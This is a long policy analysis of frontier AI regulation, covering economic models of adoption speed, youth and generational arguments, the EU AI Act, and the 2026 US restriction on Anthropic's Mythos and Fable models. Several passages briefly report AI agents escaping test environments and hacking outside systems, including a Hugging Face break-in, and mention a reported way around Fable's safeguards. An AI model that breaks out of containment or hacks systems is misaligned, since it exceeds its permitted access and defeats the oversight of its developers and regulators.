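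IFP also found that neither California's nor New York's transparency law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would require companies to report critical incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally.

However, IFP would let companies decide whether to publish most technical data on automated research, such as how often people review the AI's work and how much computing power goes to AI-designed experiments. A government would need these facts to know whether a company was approaching a dangerous threshold. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment suggest that companies may not volunteer them.

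By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on verification technology, which would let countries check each other's compliance with limits on AI. Meters in a data centre, for example, could record its power use and show roughly what kind of work its chips were doing. Inspectors could rerun a small sample of that work to check a company's account of it. A trusted AI system could examine secret files, report only whether anyone had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory.

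IFP proposes a competition to test these methods. Teams would sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that others had cheated. If the technology worked, countries could limit only the most dangerous activities instead of shutting down whole data centres.

Seven of the recommendations would protect America's lead over China. IFP estimates that lead at about eight months and thinks policy could, at best, extend it to more than two years. A longer lead would give the United States more time to be careful, but it would also give companies more computing power for the research that IFP thinks might one day need limits. The plan does not require companies to spend the extra time on safety.

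### Why slow adoption can be best

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents a formal economic model of a similar choice. In the model, each of an economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it seem less likely.

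A sector should switch to the technology when the extra output it would gain today exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on how likely a disaster seems, how soon it would come, and how likely the sector would be to get stuck with the technology afterwards.

In their numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors using the new technology can't return to the old one, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The chance of a disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, their formula has about 3% of the economy switching in the first 20 years and more than three-quarters by year 40. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption takes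 almost 60 years.

Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. The damage from a disaster grows with the technology's abilities, and when future gains are so large, a short delay loses little of their total value. Private companies would still adopt it too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A government could help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen.

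The result depends on the damage being large. If the damage in a sector would be smaller than the output it gets from the technology, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also say that faster adoption could be best if people could prevent misuse. The delay is as long as it is mostly because they assume a disaster would take 20 years to appear. If it took two years on average, the slower-growth case would reach full adoption in about 12 years. Their model is about when businesses should use a technology, not when developers should build it, so it supports rules on risky uses more directly than rules on frontier companies.

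### Learning by using AI or by testing it

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger just by letting time pass. Gans (2024) shows how much the results depend on this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He assumes instead that harms come to light only when people use AI, and that wider use reveals them sooner.

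Suppose using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 a year but has a 35% chance of also doing damage of 3 a year. The expected result in the first year is a loss of 0.05, so a cautious government might refuse. In Gans's model, though, a year of full use reveals whether AI does this damage. If people can stop using AI when it does, the second year has a 65% chance of a gain of 1 and a 35% chance of no gain or loss. Over two years, ignoring interest, the expected gain is 0.60, so the government should allow full use at once.

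If people can't stop using AI, full use has an expected loss of 0.10 over the two years. The best choice is to start with a little under half of full use, which is enough for a fair chance of discovering a problem while limiting how much of it becomes permanent. Irreversibility here justifies caution, but not waiting until someone has proved that AI is safe.

Gans's case for moving faster fails if researchers can discover the harms in a laboratory, because nobody then needs to release AI to learn about them. He thinks laboratory tests work less well for harms that depend on how people respond, such as students losing motivation or a social media algorithm changing behaviour over time. His argument applies to harms like these, which people can observe and then reduce, but not to a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to use the lesson. A government that funds better tests therefore makes it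 possible to learn about the dangers with less exposure to them.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both by using a technology and by waiting. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up the technology, and it can't undo earlier scaling. It knows at least as much as the regulator, but it gains more than society does if things go well, or suffers less if they go badly.

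They recommend an adaptive speed limit. In each period the regulator caps how far the company may go and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. Below the cap, the company chooses freely and pays no penalty.

The regulator sets the cap at the speed it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. If the company goes right up to the cap, society does as well as it would have done under the regulator's direct control. If the company goes more slowly, it has probably learned something worrying, and society, being more cautious than the company, has even more reason to want the slowdown. The cap therefore guarantees at least the result of direct control, however the company learns, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees more. Among the policies that match this guarantee, the cap is also the only one that a regulator would never have reason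 to abandon halfway.

The proof covers one company and one regulator. A rival that ignored the limit could undo its benefits, and a regulator couldn't enforce the limit without being able to measure how far a company had gone. A company might also slow down for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a shortage of money. The guarantee depends on how much the regulator knows, so governments that want to prepare could set a better limit if their officials were better informed.

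Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the limit should be today, who should set it or how to enforce it. They think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, and that the time for any policy may still be some way off. Bostrom and Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models another possible benefit of delay, which is more time for safety research.

### How the length of a race changes the right rule

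An older model, from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), simulates rival developers racing towards a large prize. Those who skip safety work move faster and save money, but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. Developers in the model tend to copy whoever is doing best.

In a short race, the final prize matters much more than the income earned along the way. Suppose skipping safety makes a developer 50% faster. If everyone skips it, they all reach the prize 1.5 times as fast, but each may lose everything. Skipping safety leaves the group worse off when the risk of disaster is above one in three, the break-even point, because 1.5 × (1 − 1/3) = 1. Even above that level, a single developer can gain by skipping safety and taking the whole prize from a careful rival. In the simulation, careful developers prevail only when the risk is above about 78%.

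Regulation helps when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers are careful anyway, and below it, they do better as a group by going fast. The range widens as more developers join the race.

In a long race, income along the way matters more than the distant prize, and developers facing a middle range of risk are more careful than is good for the group. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage developers in that range to take more risks. The same safety rule could therefore help in a short race and do harm in a long one.

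In these results, social welfare means only the developers' own gains. In the main version, a disaster hurts only the developer who caused it, and in an extension the other racers share the loss. Harm to the public isn't counted. If members of the public could die in a disaster, a risk far below 33% would be enough to justify regulation. Han and colleagues also assume that careless work never makes the race longer, for example by causing people to lose trust in AI. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to policy, but developers' private and shared interests do conflict whenever the prize is large and close.

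### Whether the binding rules would follow

Preparing first makes sense only if governments then act in time. Shakeel Hashim questioned whether they would in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, a response to an essay Amodei published in January 2026. Amodei had written that powerful AI might be only a year or two away, but he still wanted to start with transparency laws.

Hashim pointed out that ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and California did not pass SB 53 until September 2025. He saw no reason to expect binding rules in less than a year when a fairly light transparency law had taken almost three. He called the plan a gamble that Congress would "suddenly get its act together" once it had more evidence.

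That comparison makes legislatures look a little slower than they are. California's legislature had passed the stricter SB 1047 by the end of summer 2024, but the governor vetoed it. This should not reassure people who want to prepare first, because a legislature can be ready to act and still fail. Congress has done less than California. The main federal bills on frontier AI were still proposals in early December 2026. By June, Amodei himself had moved on to asking for binding tests.

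Weak government would also undermine a binding rule passed now, because a testing requirement depends on the agency that enforces it. The agency has to choose the tests, notice when a company has prepared its model to pass them, and withstand pressure to approve it. IFP's consultation list for the guidelines names seven leading American AI companies. If CAISI had all 184 of the staff IFP wants and they worked only on testing these companies' models, there would be about 26 people for each company. Private auditors would still require a capable agency. Winter and Bullock note that the two best-known plans for private regulators both depend on a skilled government office to license them. An understaffed agency would either approve models it didn't understand or create the long queues that Sacks predicted.

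Supporters of early rules can answer that agencies often become strong because a law gives them work to do, and that politicians can easily cut an advisory body with no legal duties. The Biden-era reporting rule disappeared after a change of president. Lasting preparation therefore needs legislation too, and Congress would have to find time for it.

One compromise is to pass a binding rule now that takes effect later. The SAFE AI Act does roughly this for most of its measures. The rules would then start unless Congress acted to stop them. This gives up some option value, because the rules would take effect even if the danger had faded or the technology had changed. But it limits the damage if Congress does nothing. In the worked example, if Congress did nothing, the country would face an expected loss of 20 with no rule in place, but a loss of 10 with a rule that started automatically and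 worked.

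## The argument that younger people will live with the consequences

If a rule comes too late, some people will live with the results for much longer than others. Supporters of the generational argument think this gives governments a further reason to act early. They rely on four premises:

1. People who are young today will live longest under whatever AI brings.
2. Some choices made now can't be reversed.
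3. The people making those choices will bear less of the result.
4. Young people have little power over the decision.

They conclude that decision-makers owe young people early protection.

The premise about irreversible choices matters most, because without it the complaint about power would describe something all children experience. Children never have much say in the law, and most people accept this because children will get a say as adults. An American who is 15 today can vote in three years, enter the House of Representatives at 25 and enter the Senate at 30. That person can help to undo a bad AI policy if it is still reversible, but will get a say too late if the damage is permanent.

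All four premises are factual claims, but the conclusion is about what people owe one another, so some moral principle has to connect them. Campaigners rarely state one. Some ask for protection and others for seats on committees, and these demands rest on different principles.

### Encode and the youth campaigns

The best-known advocate of this argument is Sneha Revanur. In 2020, aged 15, she campaigned against a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with an algorithm's estimate of risk. Voters rejected the measure, and the group she had founded, Encode Justice, later campaigned about AI more widely. In 2023 she told TIME that "it's our generation that's going to inherit the impacts" of what developers were building.

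That summer Revanur led ten youth organisations in writing to congressional leaders and the White House science office. They asked for more young people on AI oversight and advisory boards, and for better technical literacy in government. Revanur complained to DFD, Politico's technology newsletter, about "a generation of policymakers who are out of touch", and said the congressional staff she met rarely specialised in technology. That is a complaint about a lack of competence, which a 60-year-old engineer could remedy as well as a student. Soon afterwards, Vice President Kamala Harris invited Revanur to a roundtable on AI.

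*AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), published in May 2024, is the fullest statement of the youth case. It lists 22 demands for governments and companies to meet by 2030. Its five authors were between 19 and 22. They wrote that young people "have the greatest stake in what happens next" and that they had the most to gain from AI as well as the most to lose. Older signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Daron Acemoglu, the economist who co-wrote the model of slow adoption.

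Only three of the 22 demands mainly concern the most capable models. One is for governments to create a global authority that would limit the spread of the most dangerous abilities and monitor large-scale computing hardware. Another is for them to found an international research institute for AI safety. The third is for each country to track the training of large models, require evaluations of the most advanced ones, and make negligent developers liable. The other 19 range from labels on AI-generated content to a retraining fund and a treaty against autonomous weapons. A government could grant nearly all of these 19 without imposing any new duty on companies in how they develop frontier models.

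A month later, in an essay for TIME, Revanur objected that a few powerful men in Silicon Valley were deciding everyone's future "without the rest of us having a say". She accused them of gambling with the safety of her generation "and every generation before and after it". This is a good argument against letting companies decide alone, but retired people could make it too, because it depends on who holds power rather than on age.

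Encode Justice has since shortened its name to Encode and changed how it presents itself. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, it still called itself "the leading global youth voice" for AI guardrails. By the summer of 2026, it described itself as a small advocacy team working for "the American people", with lawyers and policy staff in several cities. Encode sponsored California's SB 53 and says it helped pass New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. It doesn't accept money from corporations or from executives at top AI companies, though its funders include the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause. Its record suggests that young campaigners can influence laws on frontier AI without basing their case on age.

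In *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users*, Gold (2026) reported in October on a youth-led campaign with four main goals: preventing catastrophic risk, leaving states free to pass their own laws, protecting people against digital fakes, and designing products that help people. The first two goals bear directly on the dispute over frontier developers, while the other two mostly concern how people encounter AI as users.

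### The youth summit at the United Nations

The first Youth and AI Summit met at United Nations headquarters in New York on 12 August 2026. The UN introduced it with the premise that young people "will live longest with the opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence".

A speaker from Palestine made the argument most directly. He said that young people would live longest under whatever governments decided this decade. He feared that AI would change jobs faster than workers could retrain, because it spreads through software and needs no new factories. He asked for a permanent youth council to review national AI policies before governments adopted them. He also asked for "not a ban, but pacing", by which he meant phasing AI into the sectors it would affect most. Governments could phase in AI this way without slowing the development of frontier models.

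Another speaker objected to describing young people as future victims. He said workers in poorer countries were earning as little as $2 an hour to label violent material to help AI models learn to filter it. In his view, members of his generation were already helping to make AI safe but had no say in the rules.

The summit ended with a declaration of 11 articles. The first would put youth representatives with full voting rights on the bodies responsible for AI policy. Another would require governments to assess the effects on workers before companies deploy high-impact systems. The rest cover matters such as access to AI, privacy, bias, the environment and the safety of children. None mentions catastrophic risk, and none would restrict the training of powerful models.

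The organisers consulted young people for three weeks before the summit. There, the chair read out each article of a first draft, asked for a show of hands, and then declared the text adopted. The organisers still plan to seek support from national missions and take the text to the General Assembly, so it is not a UN resolution. Because participants did not debate the individual articles, the text is weak evidence of what young people would choose after hearing the objections.

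### Parents and grandparents

Older people make a version of the argument on behalf of their families. In December 2025, New York parents wrote to Governor Kathy Hochul in support of the RAISE Act. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, published the letter. Some of the parents said they had lost children to the harms of chatbots and social media. The parents feared that without the law, "young people and their families will be first to bear the consequences".

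More than 150 parents signed, according to a report in The Verge included in Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2025). The collection also includes an article by two students, who asked the governor to hold AI companies to the standards of accountability that students face at school. Their argument is about fair treatment, and it would hold even if AI harmed young people no more than anyone else.

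The parents' grief is a strong reason to regulate chatbots, but the bill dealt mainly with harm on a much larger scale. The version they supported defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. In their letter, the parents gave a model that encourages self-harm in minors as an example of a catastrophic failure, but a chatbot that harmed children one at a time would not easily meet that definition. Their better argument was that a company that found a serious danger could keep it secret, whereas the bill would have required the company to tell the state's attorney general. Hochul signed the act later that month after negotiating changes, although the parents had asked her to sign it unchanged.

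Bengio argues as a father and grandfather. In *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI* (2025), he traced his alarm to January 2023, when he was trying ChatGPT while his grandson played with old toys nearby. He realised that the dangers he had expected in decades or centuries might be only years away. In *Introducing LawZero*, the June 2025 announcement of his non-profit for safer AI, he compared AI development to driving up an unfamiliar mountain road in thick fog, without guardrails. His passengers were "my children, my grandchild, my students", as quoted by eWeek.

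In April 2026, Bengio told Wiblin that for his children's sake he could not accept "even a 1% chance that we all die". He used this to justify research into a new way of training AI that was not guaranteed to work. He also said he now considered a lasting dictatorship built with AI more likely than an accidental loss of control. Such a dictatorship fits the generational argument better than extinction does, because children would live under it for longer than their grandparents, while extinction would kill people of every age.

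A father speaking for Dominica at the UN summit had the same kind of concern but drew a different conclusion. He wanted his daughter's generation to design AI systems and make decisions about them instead of only using technology built elsewhere. He asked for investment, training, and principles such as consent and respect for local knowledge, but did not mention slowing AI down.

| Advocate | Main premise | Main request |
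|---|---|---|
| Ten youth groups in 2023 | Young people have little power, and officials lack expertise | Seats on AI advisory and oversight boards |
| Revanur and colleagues | Young people have the greatest stake | 22 measures, most of them about uses of AI |
| Palestinian speaker at the summit | Young people will live longest with today's decisions | A youth council and a phased introduction of AI |
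| New York parents | Children suffer first, and companies conceal dangers | The RAISE Act without changes |
| Bengio | A disaster would be irreversible, and adults have a duty of care | Safer ways to build AI, and international agreements |

These advocates give little support for the premise that decision-makers will bear fewer of the consequences. Revanur comes closest when she accuses companies of pushing AI's risks onto others while collecting the profits, but that would be just as unfair if everyone were the same age.

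### A duty to protect those who come later

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave one of the best-known accounts of a duty to the future in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. He thought earlier moral philosophers could mostly ignore distant generations because people had little power to affect them, but that modern technology had changed this. He therefore proposed a new rule, that people should act only in ways compatible with genuine human life continuing on Earth.

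Jonas modelled this duty on the care of a newborn child. A baby can't bargain with its parents, promise them anything or repay them, but he thought they were obliged to care for it simply because it needs them and they have the power to help. He also argued that when humanity's survival is at stake, people should give more weight to a forecast of disaster than to a forecast of great benefits. He thought individuals may risk their own lives, but nobody may risk the existence of humanity. Bengio reasons in much the same way when he refuses to accept a 1% risk.

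Jonas's principle supplies the moral step that the generational argument lacks, but it applies most clearly to small children and people not yet born, who can't defend their own interests. A 24-year-old who votes or works at an AI company shares the duty to protect them. And because Jonas cared most about humanity's survival, his principle does little to settle whether a 20-year-old has a stronger claim than a 60-year-old.

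The rule of favouring the worst forecast also needs some limit. People can imagine humanity dying because it built AI, or dying in a pandemic that better AI would have prevented. The rule gives no way to choose between these forecasts, so someone still has to estimate which is more likely.

The duty Jonas describes is also a guardian's duty, which does not depend on the child's agreement. He suggested that an authoritarian government might impose the sacrifices the future required more easily than a democracy. His ideas therefore support early protection, but they do not support making young people full voting members of committees.

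### A say for everyone affected

Requests for seats and votes rest more naturally on the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin examined this principle in his 2007 paper *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*.

Goodin showed that the principle of giving a vote to everyone affected by a decision is hard to apply. Who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which in turn depends on who can vote. If a country votes on whether to build a dangerous factory, for example, its neighbours are affected only if the answer is yes. To avoid this circularity, Goodin argued that everyone who could be affected by any possible outcome should have a vote. Because this would impractically give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything, he also considered limiting what a group may do to people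 outside it.

Applied to frontier AI, Goodin's version would include the young, such as a 12-year-old in New York who has interests at stake but no vote. But it also covers a 70-year-old in Bangladesh, who has no vote in the country where most frontier companies are based and no prospect of getting one. A 20-year-old American can already vote there. By this standard, nationality excludes far more people from decisions about frontier AI than age does. The summit's speakers from Tonga and Palestine made a similar point.

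Under the principle, a person who has a fair say and is outvoted has no further complaint. Longer exposure to the consequences would justify greater influence only under a stronger version. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed one in 2010, arguing that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. On that view a teenager might deserve more influence than a pensioner, but somebody would have to measure the stakes, and people who disagree about AI would measure them differently.

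### What longer exposure adds

An example shows when people of different ages would want different policies. Suppose a 20-year-old has 60 years left to live and a 75-year-old has 12, and AI makes each year of life better or worse by one unit.

| Effect of AI | Total for the 20-year-old | Total for the 75-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| A gain of 1 every year | +60 | +12 |
| A loss of 1 every year | −60 | −12 |
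| A gain of 1 for 12 years, then a loss of 1 every year | −36 | +12 |

If AI is either good throughout or bad throughout, the younger and older person should agree on whether they want it. The younger person has five times as much at stake, but that only makes their preference stronger. A government that adds up everyone's gains and losses will already have counted the younger person's extra years. Longer exposure is then a reason to listen to young people and for officials to look beyond the next decade, but it doesn't give young people a special right to protection.

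An older and a younger person disagree only if the benefits come early and the harms come late. The older person then gains at the younger one's expense, and the younger person has a complaint about justice as well as a larger stake. Climate change roughly follows this pattern, because people who burned fuel decades ago got the benefits and left much of the damage to others.

Older decision-makers may also live with the consequences of advanced AI. Many people who want binding rules now expect dangerous systems within a few years, when most of today's legislators and executives will still be alive. An earlier danger strengthens the argument for acting quickly but weakens the claim that older decision-makers will escape it. An advocate can avoid this conflict by pointing to harms that start soon and last for decades, such as a dictatorship or the loss of a whole career. Older people would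 suffer less from these, though most would still have reason to prevent them.

The heads of the leading AI companies are not especially old. Sam Altman is 41 and Dario Amodei is 43, so both can expect to live with AI for decades. If its consequences affect them less than they affect other people, the reason will be their wealth and power rather than their age.

### How much power young people have

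American lawmakers are much older than the people they represent. When Congress convened in January 2025, the median age was 57.5 in the House and 64.7 in the Senate, according to the Pew Research Center, while the median American was about 39. Younger adults also vote less, and people under 18 cannot vote in federal elections. The Census Bureau estimated that about 48% of citizens aged 18 to 24 voted in the 2024 presidential election, compared with about 75% of those aged 65 and over.

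These figures support the premise that young people have little power, but they don't show that older lawmakers neglect the long term. Bernie Sanders, 85, and Greg Casar, 37, introduced the strictest bill on frontier AI. Don Beyer, 76, is a co-sponsor of the SAFE AI Act. Age seems to be a poor guide to how strictly a lawmaker would regulate AI.

Officials' responses to young people's requests are a more direct test. Between March and May 2026, the British government consulted the public about children's lives online. Children and young people sent 14,000 of the more than 116,000 responses. Researchers working alongside the consultation also surveyed over 9,000 people aged 10 to 21 and held seven events around the country. Illingworth (2026), in *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer*, compared what young people had said with the response the government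 published in August.

The most consistent practical demand at the seven events was for a law requiring labels on AI-generated content. Neither the government's response nor any of the 23 members of the House of Lords who debated AI and children in October mentioned labelling. But the demand came from the events, not from the 14,000 responses, so the title of Illingworth's article overstates how many young people the government ignored on this point.

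On five other concerns about AI, the results were mixed:

| Young people's concern | Government's response |
|---|---|
| Misinformation and deepfakes | Lessons in a new curriculum, taught from September 2028 |
| Chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners | Compulsory breaks for under-18s, limits on sexual content, and work on harmful mental health advice |
| Relying on AI for schoolwork | A promise of more advice |
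| AI used to spread extremist content | No mention |
| Water used by data centres | No mention |

Officials were slow even when they agreed. A 16-year-old who asked for lessons on deepfakes in May 2026 will be 18 when the lessons begin, and the chatbot rules have no start date. But young people did get some of what they wanted. In the survey, 84% supported at least one limit on the time they spent online, and the government will restrict social media overnight for 16- and 17-year-olds by default. Requests from adults who answer consultations are often ignored too, so to show that age was the reason, someone would have to compare how the government treated young people's requests with how it treated adults'.

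Officials in Northern Ireland drafted a strategy for AI in public services without consulting young people or mentioning children, according to the Children's Law Centre's *Young People's Voices* (2026). The centre, a children's rights charity, collected the views of its advisory panel of 14- to 17-year-olds and a few others, and submitted them in November. It based its case on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which gives children a right to be heard and taken seriously in matters that affect them.

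The teenagers disagreed about AI. Some found it useful for homework, budgeting or finding scholarships, while others had stopped using it because of its effects on their education or the environment. One thought young people turned to AI because doctors were hard to reach. The omission was a failure of representation, though the strategy was a draft that officials could change. The strategy also concerned public bodies' use of AI, so the omission is weak evidence about young people's influence over frontier developers.

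### Whether young people would choose regulation

If governments owe young people a say, they have to accept that young people might ask for something other than frontier regulation. Many speakers at the UN summit wanted more AI. A Zambian doctor hoped it would bring healthcare and education to communities like hers. A 24-year-old doctor from London wanted AI to speed up cancer diagnosis once trials had shown that it helped patients. A doctoral student from Pakistan asked for regulation to deal with genuine harms "without unnecessarily limiting innovation".

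Longer discussions have produced similar priorities. Canada's youth assembly on AI met in four cities over seven months, with 100 people attending in person, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Gen(Z)AI Presents Policy Recommendations for AI and Online Harms Governance in Canada* (2026). The assembly's proposals, set out in the Centre's *Gen(Z)AI*, include content labels, privacy by default, age checks and an independent body to enforce the rules. In ConnectSafely's *Youth Open Letter on Online Safety Policy*, teenage advisers from several countries asked for better design and education, and asked governments not to rely on restrictions alone.

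Surveys of whole age groups are a better guide to what young people want than campaigns or assemblies, because campaigners and people who volunteer for assemblies probably care more about AI than others their age. No campaign can establish what a whole generation wants. Encode Justice, for example, had about 1,000 members when it said it represented millions of young people, who had never elected it.

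If governments instead owe young people protection, they may sometimes have to override their wishes. Britain is doing this by banning social media for under-16s. But it let 16- and 17-year-olds switch off the new limits, because compulsory limits would have removed their ability to choose. Protecting people from frontier AI also requires evidence that it endangers them. That evidence will usually justify protecting adults too, so the victims' age adds less to the case.

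Adults can combine protection with choice by protecting young people's ability to choose later. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust until the child is old enough to use them. A parent may decide many things for a child, but should not close off important choices the child could make as an adult.

Applied to AI, this principle supports rules against outcomes that nobody could undo, such as the theft of model weights or a permanent loss of human control. It gives much less support to strict rules on harms that the next generation could correct. It also counts against laws that would be very hard to repeal, which was Ball's worry about regulating early. A long delay in developing AI can close off choices too, especially for a young person with a fatal illness that better AI might have helped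 to cure.

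## What happened when the EU acted early and the United States waited

Ball worries that early laws are hard to undo, while the opposing claim is that legislators who wait will act too late. Events between 2024 and 2026 partly test both predictions. The European Union passed a comprehensive AI law in 2024. That same year Governor Newsom vetoed the most ambitious American bill, and by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier models.

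### How the EU's law came to cover frontier models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. The draft classified AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use.

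National governments had begun to discuss that gap before ChatGPT, but its success made the problem urgent. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of such models. France, Germany and Italy objected in November and proposed that companies follow codes of conduct instead. Negotiators reached a compromise in December, and the Act came into force in August 2024.

The compromise has two levels, according to CSIS's comparison of American and European rules. Developers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10^23 operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. At 10^25 operations, they must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers. The Commission's AI Office can move a smaller model into the stricter group, which partly answers the complaint that computing thresholds miss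 dangerous small models.

The Act gives almost no detail on how to carry out these duties, so experts spent most of a year writing a voluntary code of practice, which Meta refused to sign. Developers who do sign must use outside evaluators unless their model resembles one already known to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

The duties on general-purpose models started in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The EU therefore took more than five years to get from a first draft to powers it could use.

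Six days before those powers began, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed most of the high-risk duties, which were also due to start on 2 August. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. The duties were delayed mainly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply. The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people.

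### Whether the Act came too soon

The EU had to postpone the part of the Act that it wrote first. The delay supports the argument for waiting, since companies had spent years preparing for duties that officials weren't ready to apply. But the delay happened because the EU lacked the standards to regulate products such as biased hiring software, not because anyone had found such software harmless. That supports building capacity first at least as much as it supports waiting.

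The Commission now seems likely to use the rules that came last, those on general-purpose models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, because their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked outside systems. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

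Those rules benefited from delay because their drafters had seen ChatGPT. The early start also helped, because the EU, unlike Congress, already had a bill before its Parliament to which negotiators could add the rules. This let them reach a deal about a year after ChatGPT's release.

The investigations could still fail. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this covers the hacking incidents, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies intended their tests as simulations, but the models reached real computers, so each side could use the text to support its case. A decision may also take years. The Commission took two years to issue its first fine when it investigated the social network X under a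 different law.

European legislators amended the Act less than two years after it came into force, sooner than Ball's fear of lock-in would lead one to expect. But postponing a duty is easier than abolishing it, and the high-risk categories from the 2021 draft are still in the law.

### What California gave up with SB 1047

SB 1047 was stricter on frontier developers than the AI Act. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, explains that developers would have had to write a safety plan, publish a redacted copy, share it with the attorney general and review it every year. They would also have had to be able to shut a model down. The bill also put duties on the operators of large computing clusters. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. The EU's rules became law and SB 1047 did not, but an American state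 legislature had approved the stricter rules.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He commissioned a report from outside experts, published in June 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills moved towards transparency and away from liability.

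SB 53 did little about Newsom's objection. Its main duties apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue that train models above its computing threshold. An earlier version would have required the attorney general to alert legislators if smaller developers became dangerous, but they removed that clause. Using public estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above California's threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen more above the EU's. Mythos was not among the three, so the count mainly shows how little outsiders know about how companies train their models.

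The veto left California without two rules it might have used in the summer of 2026. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits from January 2026. It would also have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including cases where a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested, if this made a critical harm more likely. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in anyway, so the missing reporting duty probably made little difference in that case, but the public had to rely on the company's choice to disclose it.

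### Mythos and the orders of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. By the company's account, the model could discover unknown flaws in all the leading browsers and operating systems and use them to break in. Anthropic itself chose to restrict access to it. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no regulator could have required this. California's SB 53 had been in force for three months but gave the state no power to stop a release, and the European Commission's enforcement powers would not take effect for another four months.

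The White House then changed its position several times. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said officials were considering an order requiring companies to prove such models safe before release. President Trump called off a signing ceremony in May over doubts about the policy, then signed a similar order on 2 June, less than two weeks later (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*). In an earlier draft, the White House had asked for access to models 90 days before release (Defense One, 2026, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*), and in the final version it asked for 30.

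The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, relies on cooperation. It told agencies to develop secret tests of how well models could hack, and to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days. Under the scheme, a developer could give the government up to 30 days with a model before offering it to other trusted partners. The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for AI models.

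Ten days later, officials imposed something close to one. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with strict safeguards, and officials had heard of a way around the safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, could use either model (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

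Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes the reason for the directive. The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, already known flaws, and said other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

The department published neither the order nor its reasons. The order's legal basis was most likely a 2018 export law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. That law lets officials tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China but had never used one so broadly.

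The United States lifted the restriction on 30 June 2026, after 18 days. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic promised in return to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he could restore the restriction if the company broke its promises. The United States had no AI law when it cut Europeans off from a frontier model, and some European lawmakers complained that Washington had a "kill switch" for technology that Europeans relied on.

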